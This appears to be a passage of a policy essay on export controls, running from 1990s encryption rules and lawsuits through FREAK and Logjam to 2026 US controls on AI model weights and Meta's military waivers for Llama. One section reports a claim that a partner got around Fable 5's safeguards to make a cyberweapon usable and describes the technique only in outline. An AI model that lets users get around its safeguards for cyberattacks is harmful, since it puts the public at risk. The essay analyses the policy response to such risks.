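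From 1998, the government used license exceptions to let exporters sell encryption to whole categories of foreign buyers without an individual license. The Bureau of Export Administration (1998) began with banks in September. In December, its *Encryption Items* (1998) added insurers, hospitals, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. *Encryption Items* also dropped the requirement for a key recovery plan and allowed exports to nearly everyone of 56-bit products, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation had already broken a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

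Most of these exemptions came with conditions. A merchant could use strong encryption for orders and payments, but not for general messaging or joint research. Arms makers and foreign governments could not use the merchants' exemption. The medical exemption excluded foreign military hospitals and foreign drug manufacturers, presumably because of worries about chemical and biological weapons.

These conditions resemble the use restrictions in an AI license and were about as hard to monitor. An airline that had strong encryption software for selling tickets could have used it for other business. The government partly addressed this by limiting the type of product, since a program designed to process orders is poorly suited to sending private messages.

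The browser companies built the exemption for banks into their software. The export version of a browser contained 128-bit encryption but used it only when a website presented a special certificate, which at first only financial institutions could get. This let a bank's customers abroad connect securely without a different browser. Because the strong encryption was already on users' computers, an Australian program called Fortify could switch it on in Netscape for all websites.

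In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) removed most of the distinctions between private buyers. It allowed exports of any key length to companies and individuals, usually after a technical review. A company could start exporting 30 days after submitting a complete request unless the government told it otherwise. The table compares what each buyer could get without an individual license, excluding products with key recovery.

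| Foreign buyer | From December 1998 | From January 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subsidiary of a US company | Any key length, for internal use | Any key length, with no review |
| Bank, insurer or civilian hospital in an approved country | Any key length | Any key length |
| Online merchant in an approved country | Any key length, for sales only | Any key length |
| Other private company | 56 bits | Any key length |
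| Government | 56 bits | Retail products of any key length |
| Anyone in the seven embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea | No exemption | No exemption |

The rules were simplest for free source code, which officials had little means of controlling. A programmer could post it online after emailing the government a copy or a link, and did not have to check who downloaded it. Under the rule, putting code on a public website did not by itself count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country.

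### Why foreign governments stayed restricted

After January 2000, foreign governments were the main buyers who still needed permission. They could buy retail products like anyone else, but needed a license for most other products, such as specialized network equipment. The same applied to services. A foreign phone company could use American encryption to protect the public's calls, but needed a license to run a private network for a government agency. The US government said it might look favorably on applications for civil uses.

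American intelligence agencies most wanted to read the messages of foreign governments, so it made sense to keep controls on sales to those governments after dropping them for other buyers. Governments were also among the easiest buyers to restrict. A ministry that orders a large, customized system has to deal directly with the supplier, so the supplier knows who the customer is. An exporter of retail software doesn't know who buys it in a shop, which may be why the rule let governments buy retail software freely. However, a ministry has the money to buy from a Swiss or Israeli company instead, or to hire its own cryptographers.

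In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* eased restrictions on government buyers in the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan, Australia and Poland, by treating them the same as private buyers. Restrictions on exports to other governments narrowed over time. By 2007, the U.S. Department of Commerce was reporting that they covered only a limited range of products, including high-end network equipment and encryption tailored for government use.

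### Three lawsuits over source code

Three Americans challenged the controls as violations of free speech. None of the cases produced a final ruling on whether the government could require a license to publish encryption code.

Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included printed source code. The department let him export the book but then ruled that a disk containing the same code was a munition. In March 1996, a federal trial court in Washington dismissed Karn's lawsuit. The judge assumed that the code was speech but held that the government was regulating it because of what encryption could do abroad, not because of the ideas it expressed. The judge also held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision to put the disk on the munitions list. In 1997, an appeals court sent the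 case back because the Commerce Department had taken over the controls. It did not rule on free speech.

Daniel Bernstein had more success, though it was temporary. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had designed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that he needed a license to export his academic paper, his source code and even his instructions in English. In May 1999, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. It found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code was different because it could control a computer, but the court held that having a practical function did not remove the protection for expression.

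After finding that the code was speech, the panel struck down the licensing system as a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before someone can publish. Courts accept such rules only with strict safeguards, and this one had few. Officials had to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but the president had no deadline. A rejected applicant could not go to court.

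The ruling covered source code as cryptographers use it and left open whether compiled programs are speech. Model weights are an even harder case, since people neither write nor read them. On September 30, less than five months after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government then relaxed its rules, the rehearing never took place, and a trial court dismissed the case in 2003.

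Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a license to export an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. The trial court ruled that source code was too functional for First Amendment protection. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

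*Junger* is the most lasting of the three rulings because no court withdrew it, but it did not strike down the controls. The Sixth Circuit said that national security can outweigh free speech, and that the evidence so far did not settle whether it did here. The government would need to show that the harms were real and that the rules would reduce them. The court sent the case back for a judge to consider the new, looser regulations, under which Junger could probably have posted his programs if he notified the government by email.

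These lawsuits were one of several pressures on the government to end the controls. Software companies had been lobbying against the rules for years, foreign competitors were gaining customers, and the government had already begun loosening the controls in 1998. People often credit the lawsuits with ending the controls, and the White House did announce its new policy four months after Bernstein's victory. But the lawsuits probably mattered most for free source code, which the government restricted much less than anything companies sold.

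### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

The controls damaged internet security long after they ended. In the 1990s, websites had to support the weakened encryption so that people with export browsers could connect. Many server programs still included it fifteen years later, when hardly anyone needed it.

In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could ask the website for its old export encryption. The browser had not asked for this, but because of a bug it accepted the weak key anyway. The CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains that an attacker could then factor the key, which was at most 512 bits long, and read the traffic. (These are public keys, which attackers can break without trying every value, so 512 bits is weak.)

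The bug affected Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome. According to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015), 36.7% of the secure web servers that browsers trusted would still provide an export key on the day of the announcement. The NSA's website was among those affected.

A related attack, Logjam, came to light two months later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. Nearly all of these relied on one of two 512-bit prime numbers. The researchers spent a week on calculations for each prime and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Unlike FREAK, Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol's design, so even a browser without bugs was at risk.

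These percentages measure how many servers were exposed, not how often anyone attacked them. An attacker also had to be able to alter the traffic, and browser makers soon released fixes. The 1990s rules were meant to weaken encryption only for foreigners, but the old export option eventually put Americans at risk too because both groups used the same servers.

### Failure or delay

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, cite the 1999 survey as evidence that the export controls failed. (Schneier wrote the textbook that Karn tried to export.) Their conclusion is right if the aim was to keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it. PGP was available abroad from 1991, and by 1999 a company could choose from at least 167 strong foreign products.

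Kaufman, who opposed the controls, wrote in 1996 that they had succeeded by "one very important measure", because the world had no widely deployed encryption and most communication still traveled unencrypted. In 2001 the U.S. Department of Commerce also argued that controls could be "very effective", because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption.

Both sides can be right because they are judging different groups of users. People who look for strong encryption need only one good product from any country, while people who never think about encryption get whatever their browser or email program provides. In the late 1990s, those programs mostly came from a few American companies that obeyed the law. The 1999 survey quotes a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that US software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged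 American companies from improving the security of their general-purpose software.

Counts of products are weak evidence about this second group. *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) found 865 encryption products, 546 of them from outside the United States. That is fewer foreign products than a survey found in 1999, although far more people were using encryption by 2016. The two surveys used different methods, but a product count that can fall while use grows is a poor guide to how many people have protection.

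A reasonable estimate is that the controls delayed strong default encryption by five years for foreign users of the main American browsers, who had mostly 40-bit protection from about 1995 to 2000. The delay to encryption in general is less certain because the controls were not the only obstacle. Encryption slowed the computers of the time, few customers demanded it, and the RSA method that browsers relied on was under a US patent until 2000. Even without the controls, encrypted page views did not reach half of the web's total until about 2017.

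Whether the delay was justified depends on what American intelligence learned from weakly encrypted messages, which is secret. The U.S. Department of Commerce repeatedly determined that any economic harm did not exceed the benefit to foreign policy, but it had little reason to conclude that its own rules were a mistake. The harms are easier to see. American companies lost sales, foreign customers shopped online with keys that a student could break in an afternoon, and the FREAK and Logjam attacks followed in 2015.

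The controls may still have had some benefit even though careful targets could escape them, because many spies, officials and criminals use whatever software is on their computers. A National Research Council committee, also quoted in the 1999 survey, concluded in 1996 that widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them, which is roughly what the government did. On that view, the controls could only delay widespread encryption, and they worked mainly against people who did not know that their encryption was weak.

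## Export controls on model weights

The US government restricts exports of software and technical information, but the rules mostly do not apply to open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports require a license. In June 2026, the department used that power against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Anthropic shut down two hosted models worldwide within hours. The same action would not have worked on a model whose weights were already public.

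### The published exclusion

Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations excludes most published software and technology from the regulations. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, material counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. A developer therefore normally needs no export license to post weights for anyone to download, even if a foreign military laboratory downloads them first.

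The exclusion makes practical sense because stopping one American from sending a public file abroad achieves little. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also connects it to the First Amendment value of free access to information.

An official who read the definition strictly could treat a RAIL license's requirement to pass on its use restrictions, or Meta's exclusion of people in the European Union, as a limit on redistributing the model. A developer that added a use restriction for safety reasons would then lose an exclusion from export controls that it would have kept under the Apache license. BIS does not appear to have taken this view, and lawyers generally describe open-weight models as exempt without distinguishing between licenses.

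The government can also change the exclusion, because it is only a regulation. In 1996 the government denied the exclusion to encryption software, and it could try to do the same for weights.

### Entry 4E091

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule dealt mainly with chips but added an entry for weights, 4E091. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. BIS used computation as a rough measure of a model's capability. A data center with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would take about 116 days to reach the threshold.

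A company needed a license to send such weights to any country. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries. Nobody could export the weights to the lowest tier. Outside the top tier, only companies headquartered in a top-tier country could store them, and their data centers had to meet strict standards for computer security, physical security and staff.

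Open-weight models were exempt, however much computation went into training them. The Commerce Department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. As a result, a company needed a license to store its best model on a secure server in Brazil but could have published the same model's weights online without one. Few companies would have done so just to avoid the license requirement, since publishing the weights gives away the product.

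The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the change as a policy of not enforcing the rule, which would leave its text in place, but in either case entry 4E091 no longer restricts anyone.

### The directive to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs an export license, with immediate effect and no public consultation. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

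The order required Anthropic to get a license before exporting its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models or releasing them to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, unless they were permanent residents.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about why this was necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version, as told by former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws it had found were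 minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It kept its other models running.

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5, the model for the general public.

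By July 1, the government had lifted the controls on both models. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to bring Fable 5 back gradually and had clearance to release Mythos 5 to US organizations. The company was still working with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

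The government got what it wanted without having to show that the order was legal. Commerce cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule against helping military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that there was no precedent for using that rule to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

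A more basic problem is that someone who uses a hosted model gets answers but never receives the weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

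Commerce could answer that foreign users might extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, without seeing its weights. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat showing a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

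Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that some of the models' answers could be controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and this might include instructions for a cyberattack. But Commerce restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such items. To justify a complete ban this way, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep the dangerous answers from foreign users.

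Harvard Law Review also says Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the published exclusion because so many people had access to Fable 5. That argument seems weak, since the public could use the model but could not get a copy of it.

Anthropic complied, but Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the models' outputs were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects. The government lifted the controls about a week later, so the court may never rule on whether access to a model is an export.

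### The same order after publication

The directive worked because Anthropic controlled every running copy of the models. The chance of detection in the compliance inequality was close to 100%, since officials could check whether the service was still online. Anthropic also had a lot to lose by defying the Commerce Department.

Suppose Anthropic had instead published Fable 5's weights a week before the letter. The published exclusion would normally have put the weights outside the regulations. The government could have asked Anthropic and American sharing sites to take the files down, and most would probably have agreed. But people abroad would already have had copies that neither Anthropic nor the government could switch off.

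The June 26 exemption, which gave selected organizations access to Mythos 5, would also have been pointless if everyone else had already had access.

The government could also reverse its decision on a hosted model. The shutdown lasted 19 days, and if the risk was as small as Anthropic claimed, the damage was mostly lost business and annoyed customers. A mistaken decision to publish dangerous weights could not be undone. But because a shutdown is easy, it is tempting to order one on thin evidence. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and that the defense secretary, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order.

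### Where controls could still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still help at the right "chokepoints". Khawam was a State Department lawyer for more than a decade and advised on export controls there, according to his Just Security profile, *Joe Khawam*.

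A useful chokepoint is a step that users can't easily skip and where a government can intervene. For the weights themselves, the last such step comes just before publication, when one known company holds all the copies. A government could require a license at that point, but it would have to narrow the export-control exclusion for published material.

Chips are another candidate for control because running a large model for many users takes a lot of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim rule on November 15 to stop people from evading limits on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries. The rule restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to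 place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It could make training new models or serving existing ones more expensive for Chinese companies, but it does not affect users who have already downloaded a model and own the hardware to run it.

Hosting companies are also easy to find. If BIS is right that remote access counts as an export, it could try to require American hosts to get a license before serving foreign customers. But a host running published weights could argue that the exclusion for published material covers them, and foreign customers could use a host in another country.

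A more skeptical assessment of export controls in general appeared on the law and policy site Just Security in August 2026. According to the article, controls can gain time and protect some military technologies, but they can't determine which country leads in AI when developers everywhere are adapting open models.

### Proposals to limit open releases

Several writers proposed in 2026 that governments or developers should restrict the models themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered system in which developers release a model more openly only after a rigorous risk assessment shows it is safe enough. The decision would then come before publication, when restrictions can still be effective. However, someone has to set the standard, and users can later fine-tune away the safeguards that the assessors tested.

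In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what an outright ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban could stop American companies from posting new models, but removing existing models from private computers would be far harder. The most capable existing models also come from China.

In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other technology companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions", warning that restrictions would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). An open letter on Microsoft's website (2026) also says that open models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that the greatest potential threat to that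 leadership is policies that impede domestic open-weight developers.

The companies have a commercial interest in the issue, since Nvidia sells chips for running models and Meta publishes its own models. Their prediction about Chinese systems is still plausible, because customers who want to run a model privately would have few other options.

Another article on Just Security opposes export controls on open models. It argues that developers would have to check who each user was, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse within the United States. It recommends judging models one by one.

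The main disagreement over these proposals is how much an American restriction would reduce the danger. If a Chinese model is just as good at the dangerous task, people would mainly download that model instead. If the American model is a year ahead, withholding it could give defenders a year to prepare. The benefit could therefore differ for biology, hacking and surveillance, and could change with each release.

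### The rules in the United States and China

The US government has so far sided mostly with the opponents of restrictions. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt from the government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models. The government has not published the framework for that review, and which models it covers remains unclear, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). An exemption for open weights would be odd if the purpose is safety, since nobody can withdraw a published model after a problem appears.

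The US government has treated Chinese models less generously. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes bans on government purchases and efforts to build up American alternatives. As of October 15, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations that need special permission to receive American goods. Six days later, Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported a protest from China's commerce ministry, so this may have changed.

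China is moving toward export controls on model weights. On October 16, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, with public comment open until November 15. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) also introduced a registration requirement that took effect immediately and lasts until the final list takes effect. Before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, a company must report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value.

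China's draft export controls would ban exports of large models trained on what the country classifies as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The draft would also ban exports of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defense or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that it would ban exports of tools for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools for finding security flaws.

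These rules allow for open releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that licensing would be simpler for open-source exports and that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. That exemption should cover GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public, but not necessarily its successor. An account linked to the state broadcaster said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly.

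| Activity | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreigners use a hosted model | No general license requirement. The June order to Anthropic has ended | Outside the proposed controls |
| A company publishes new weights | Normally no license, under the published exclusion | Registration if the technology is listed. Simplified licensing proposed |
| People share weights that are already public | Normally outside the regulations | Outside the proposed controls |
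| A company sends closed weights abroad | No dedicated entry since the withdrawal of 4E091 | Registration if listed. License or ban proposed for some models |

The US and Chinese governments have taken nearly opposite approaches. In June, the US government restricted online access to two models but left published weights alone. China's draft leaves online access alone, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains, and focuses on transfers of the technology itself. China's approach better fits how models are distributed, because a company can close an account at any time but can withhold a file only before releasing it.

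How strictly China will apply its rules is uncertain. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing wants both open models and security but has not decided how to balance them. Open releases help Chinese companies gain users abroad and undercut expensive American services. Webster thinks growing cyber capabilities are a more likely reason for a crackdown than fear of dissidents, whom the state can already track online.

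### How far the encryption comparison goes

People who oppose controls on weights can point to the 1990s, when the government tried to control files that anyone could copy. The comparison holds up well on copying. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up four bits, the file is about 1.4 terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over three hours. That is slower than downloading PGP, but it needs to succeed only once per country. (The trick of exporting code in books would not work. At 4,000 characters a page, K3 would fill about 700 million pages.)

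The biggest difference between encryption and model weights is computing power. An ordinary computer could run PGP, so governments could not restrict its use by controlling hardware. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A government that controls chips can therefore limit how many people a foreign company serves with a model, even if the company already has the weights.

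The difference is smaller for a single user. Muse Spark Open fits on two desktop computers, and someone planning a crime does not need to run it for many users. Chip controls are better suited to limiting a foreign cloud company or a military that wants to run thousands of copies than to stopping an individual.

Foreign supply makes it hard to control both encryption and model weights. The 1999 survey found encryption products from 35 countries, and American restrictions on weights would now face strong Chinese competition. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* reports that K3 ranked above Fable 5 on a web programming leaderboard when Moonshot released K3's weights in July. The US government had lifted its controls on Fable 5 less than a month earlier. But this ranking does not show that K3 matches Fable 5 in offensive cyber abilities, and Webster cites a US and British government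 analysis that found recent Chinese models significantly behind in that area.

Frontier-scale open models also come from fewer suppliers than encryption software did in the 1990s. A few good programmers in Dublin or Zurich could write an encryption program, whereas training a leading model takes a large company and many chips. Webster is sure that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Washington and Beijing together could therefore cut off much of the supply of new frontier-scale open models, which no two governments could have done for encryption. They have shown little sign of wanting to do this, and neither could recall the models already in circulation.

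### Whether weights are speech

Courts protected encryption source code in *Bernstein* and *Junger* because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is unclear whether the same protection covers model weights.

The argument for protection is that weights are information, and that publishing them lets others study, criticize and build on a model. Researchers can learn things from weights that they can't learn from a hosted service. A license requirement would also be a prior restraint, the kind of rule that *Bernstein* struck down. Code kept its protection in both cases even though it also directs a computer.

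One argument for export controls on model weights is that restricting weights is closer to restricting a machine than a book, because people don't write or read weights. A programmer can understand another programmer's idea by reading source code, but can learn almost nothing from a list of billions of numbers until a computer runs it. Developers can still publish papers explaining how they built a model without releasing the model itself.

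Doubts about copyright in weights complicate the speech argument but do not defeat it. If automated training leaves a model without a human author, it is less clear whose speech the weights are. But free speech does not depend on copyright. People can publish old books or tables of facts that nobody owns, and readers have an interest in receiving them.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) concludes that the question is unsettled but that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections. The withdrawn *Bernstein* ruling suggests these might include a firm deadline for decisions and a right to go to court after a refusal. A letter like the one Anthropic received, which took effect immediately and gave little explanation, would be a poor way to control publication.

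Even if weights are speech, the government could restrict them for a strong enough reason. Under *Junger*, it would have to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. Foreign supply is therefore a legal problem as well as a practical one, because it would be hard to justify restricting an American developer if a Chinese company had already published a model that could do the same damage.

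## How governments are exempted

Meta bans military use of its Llama models but has granted the US military and several allied governments a waiver, which lets a particular party do what the license forbids. The US government probably did not need one, because under federal law Meta could have sought compensation but could not have made it stop using the models.

### Meta's announcements

Meta announced the first waiver on November 4, 2024, days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), the company's president of global affairs, wrote that Llama was available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to "private sector partners supporting their work". He named 14 companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Microsoft. In *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024), Bloomberg Law described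 the waiver as an approval and noted that Meta's policy forbade such projects.

The list of countries grew almost immediately. A Meta spokesperson said the company would share its technology with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, according to Deccan Herald. NDTV noted that Israel was not on the list.

In September 2025, Meta extended permission to use Llama to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Galvin, 2025). In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Kaplan (2025) wrote for Meta that the company would consider more countries "in consultation with the US government", so Washington has a say in which foreign armies get Meta's permission.

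Kaplan also explained that governments like downloadable models because they can fine-tune Llama on secret data, run it on classified networks and put it on devices in the field without sending anything to an AI provider. Meta can't check what governments do with the model, as its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms.

### What contractors built

Most of the military projects that Meta has publicized involve support work. Oracle used Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin's engineers built a virtual assistant with expert knowledge of a government flight simulator to help them write software for the simulator. The US Army's Combined Arms Support Command worked with Meta on a pilot project to speed up routine repairs.

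Other projects are closer to combat. Scale AI fine-tuned Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which can help plan military operations and analyze an adversary's vulnerabilities, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. EdgeRunner AI made a version that runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. Its uses include finding safe places to land an aircraft and calculating how much food and water a unit needs.

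The defense startup Legion Intelligence put Llama into SOFChat, a system for US special operations forces. Meta (2025) states that SOFChat lets them write intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video nine times faster. Meta is promoting its own model and doesn't explain how these figures were measured. But SOFChat was in use across the command, and no one has shown comparable use of ChatBIT.

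### A waiver with few written terms

Meta exempted governments through announcements, without changing the public license. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which it published after the first waiver, makes no exception for governments in its military ban, although one extra sentence could have exempted the US government. Meta may also have signed separate agreements with agencies or contractors, but it has not published any.

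The announcements leave the scope of the waiver vague. Clegg and Kaplan both wrote that countries are responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law, but neither listed which military uses are permitted or forbidden, and neither ruled out weapons.

It is also unclear whether Meta waived anything besides the military ban. Meta separately prohibits using Llama to create malware or operate critical infrastructure. Clegg mentioned strengthening cyber defenses, but most people would not read that as permission for an army's hackers to write malware with Llama. A careful lawyer for a military hacking unit would want explicit written permission.

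It is also unclear whether the exemption covers subcontractors. The phrase "private sector partners supporting their work" is broad enough to include a small firm hired by Lockheed Martin, but Meta has not defined it.

Kaplan also doesn't mention in his announcement that Meta excludes European companies from the Llama 4 models that handle images. A defense company in Munich could therefore have Meta's approval to use Llama to help the German army but no license to download the latest version.

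For cases that the announcements don't settle, agencies and "government partners" with a prohibited use can email Meta a detailed request, and Meta decides case by case.

Neither announcement says how long the permission lasts or whether Meta can withdraw it. Under general principles of American contract law, a party can often withdraw a waiver by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on it so heavily that withdrawal would be unfair. An army that had spent two years building on Llama would have a good argument that withdrawal was unfair, and it would still have the model files even if Meta withdrew permission.

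The waiver appears to remain in place. In August 2026, Meta still displayed the military ban for Llama 3, and the FAQ still invited requests for exceptions. But the waiver matters less with each new release. Muse Glimmer's license has no military ban. If Muse Spark Open's license has one, governments could not assume that announcements about Llama cover that model.

### Copyright claims against the United States

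A government can normally be sued only if it has agreed to be. The United States agreed to copyright lawsuits in a statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b). The copyright owner must sue in the Court of Federal Claims, a court in Washington that hears claims for money against the government. The owner can recover "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get an injunction.

The statute also protects contractors and subcontractors that infringe while working for the government "with the authorization or consent of the Government". The copyright owner has to bring its claim against the United States instead of the company. If the Pentagon told a contractor to copy a restricted model for a weapons project, the licensor could not use copyright law to stop either of them.

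The government's standard contract clause on authorization and consent covers patents, not copyrights, so a contractor seeking protection under Section 1498 might have to prove that the government had approved the copying in some other way. The section also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

A licensor of model weights would struggle to get even that far, because it is doubtful that copyright protects weights and, under MDY v. Blizzard, a use that the license forbids usually does not infringe copyright.

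That leaves a contract claim, which the licensor would also normally bring in the Court of Federal Claims, and normally only for money. The licensor would first have to show that the government had made a contract. Only officials with the proper authority can bind the United States, and a sergeant who clicks "I accept" on a download page does not have that authority.

Section 1498 also changes the compliance inequality. Suppose a military license for a model would cost $100,000 and an agency uses the model without one. If the licensor has a 50% chance of finding out and winning, and the court awards the price of the license, the agency's expected loss is $50,000. Leaving aside legal fees and interest, an agency that weighed only costs would never buy the license. A private company would also have to consider that a court might order it to shut down the whole project.

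The award could be even smaller for a model that the licensor gives away, because there is no price to base it on. The statute does allow the $750 per work that copyright law sets as minimum damages for private infringers, but normally only if the owner registered the copyright in time.

### Bitmanagement v. United States

The US Navy's use of BS Contact Geo, a program for viewing three-dimensional maps and scenes, tested these rules on a large scale. Bitmanagement, a small German company, made the program. The Navy bought just over a hundred licenses through a reseller and, from 2013, installed the program on hundreds of thousands of computers.

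Bitmanagement sued in the Court of Federal Claims in 2016 for about $596 million. The Navy replied that the company had known about the plan and gone along with it. In 2019 the court agreed that the Navy had an implied license, meaning unwritten permission inferred from the parties' conduct.

The Federal Circuit, which had also decided Jacobsen v. Katzer, reversed the result in 2021. It accepted that the Navy had an implied license, but held that the license required the Navy to use a tracking program that limited how many people could run the software at once. The Navy had not used the program properly, so its copies infringed Bitmanagement's copyright.

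Bitmanagement had won on the point that matters most in license cases, but it recovered little money. The Federal Circuit ruled that the company could not charge for every installation and that the damages should reflect how much the Navy had used the program beyond what the license allowed. Few sailors had ever opened the program, and in 2022 the Court of Federal Claims awarded $154,400 plus interest. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in January 2025.

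| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Bitmanagement's original claim | About $596 million |
| Award, before interest | $154,400 |
| Award for each $1,000 claimed | About 26 cents |
| Award for each computer | Less than 40 cents |

The original claim was an opening demand, so the gap overstates how bad the result was. But the case took more than eight years, even though Bitmanagement had advantages that Meta would lack against the Pentagon. It sold its software at a known price, nobody doubted that it owned a copyright, and the Navy had records of the installations.

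### Other governments

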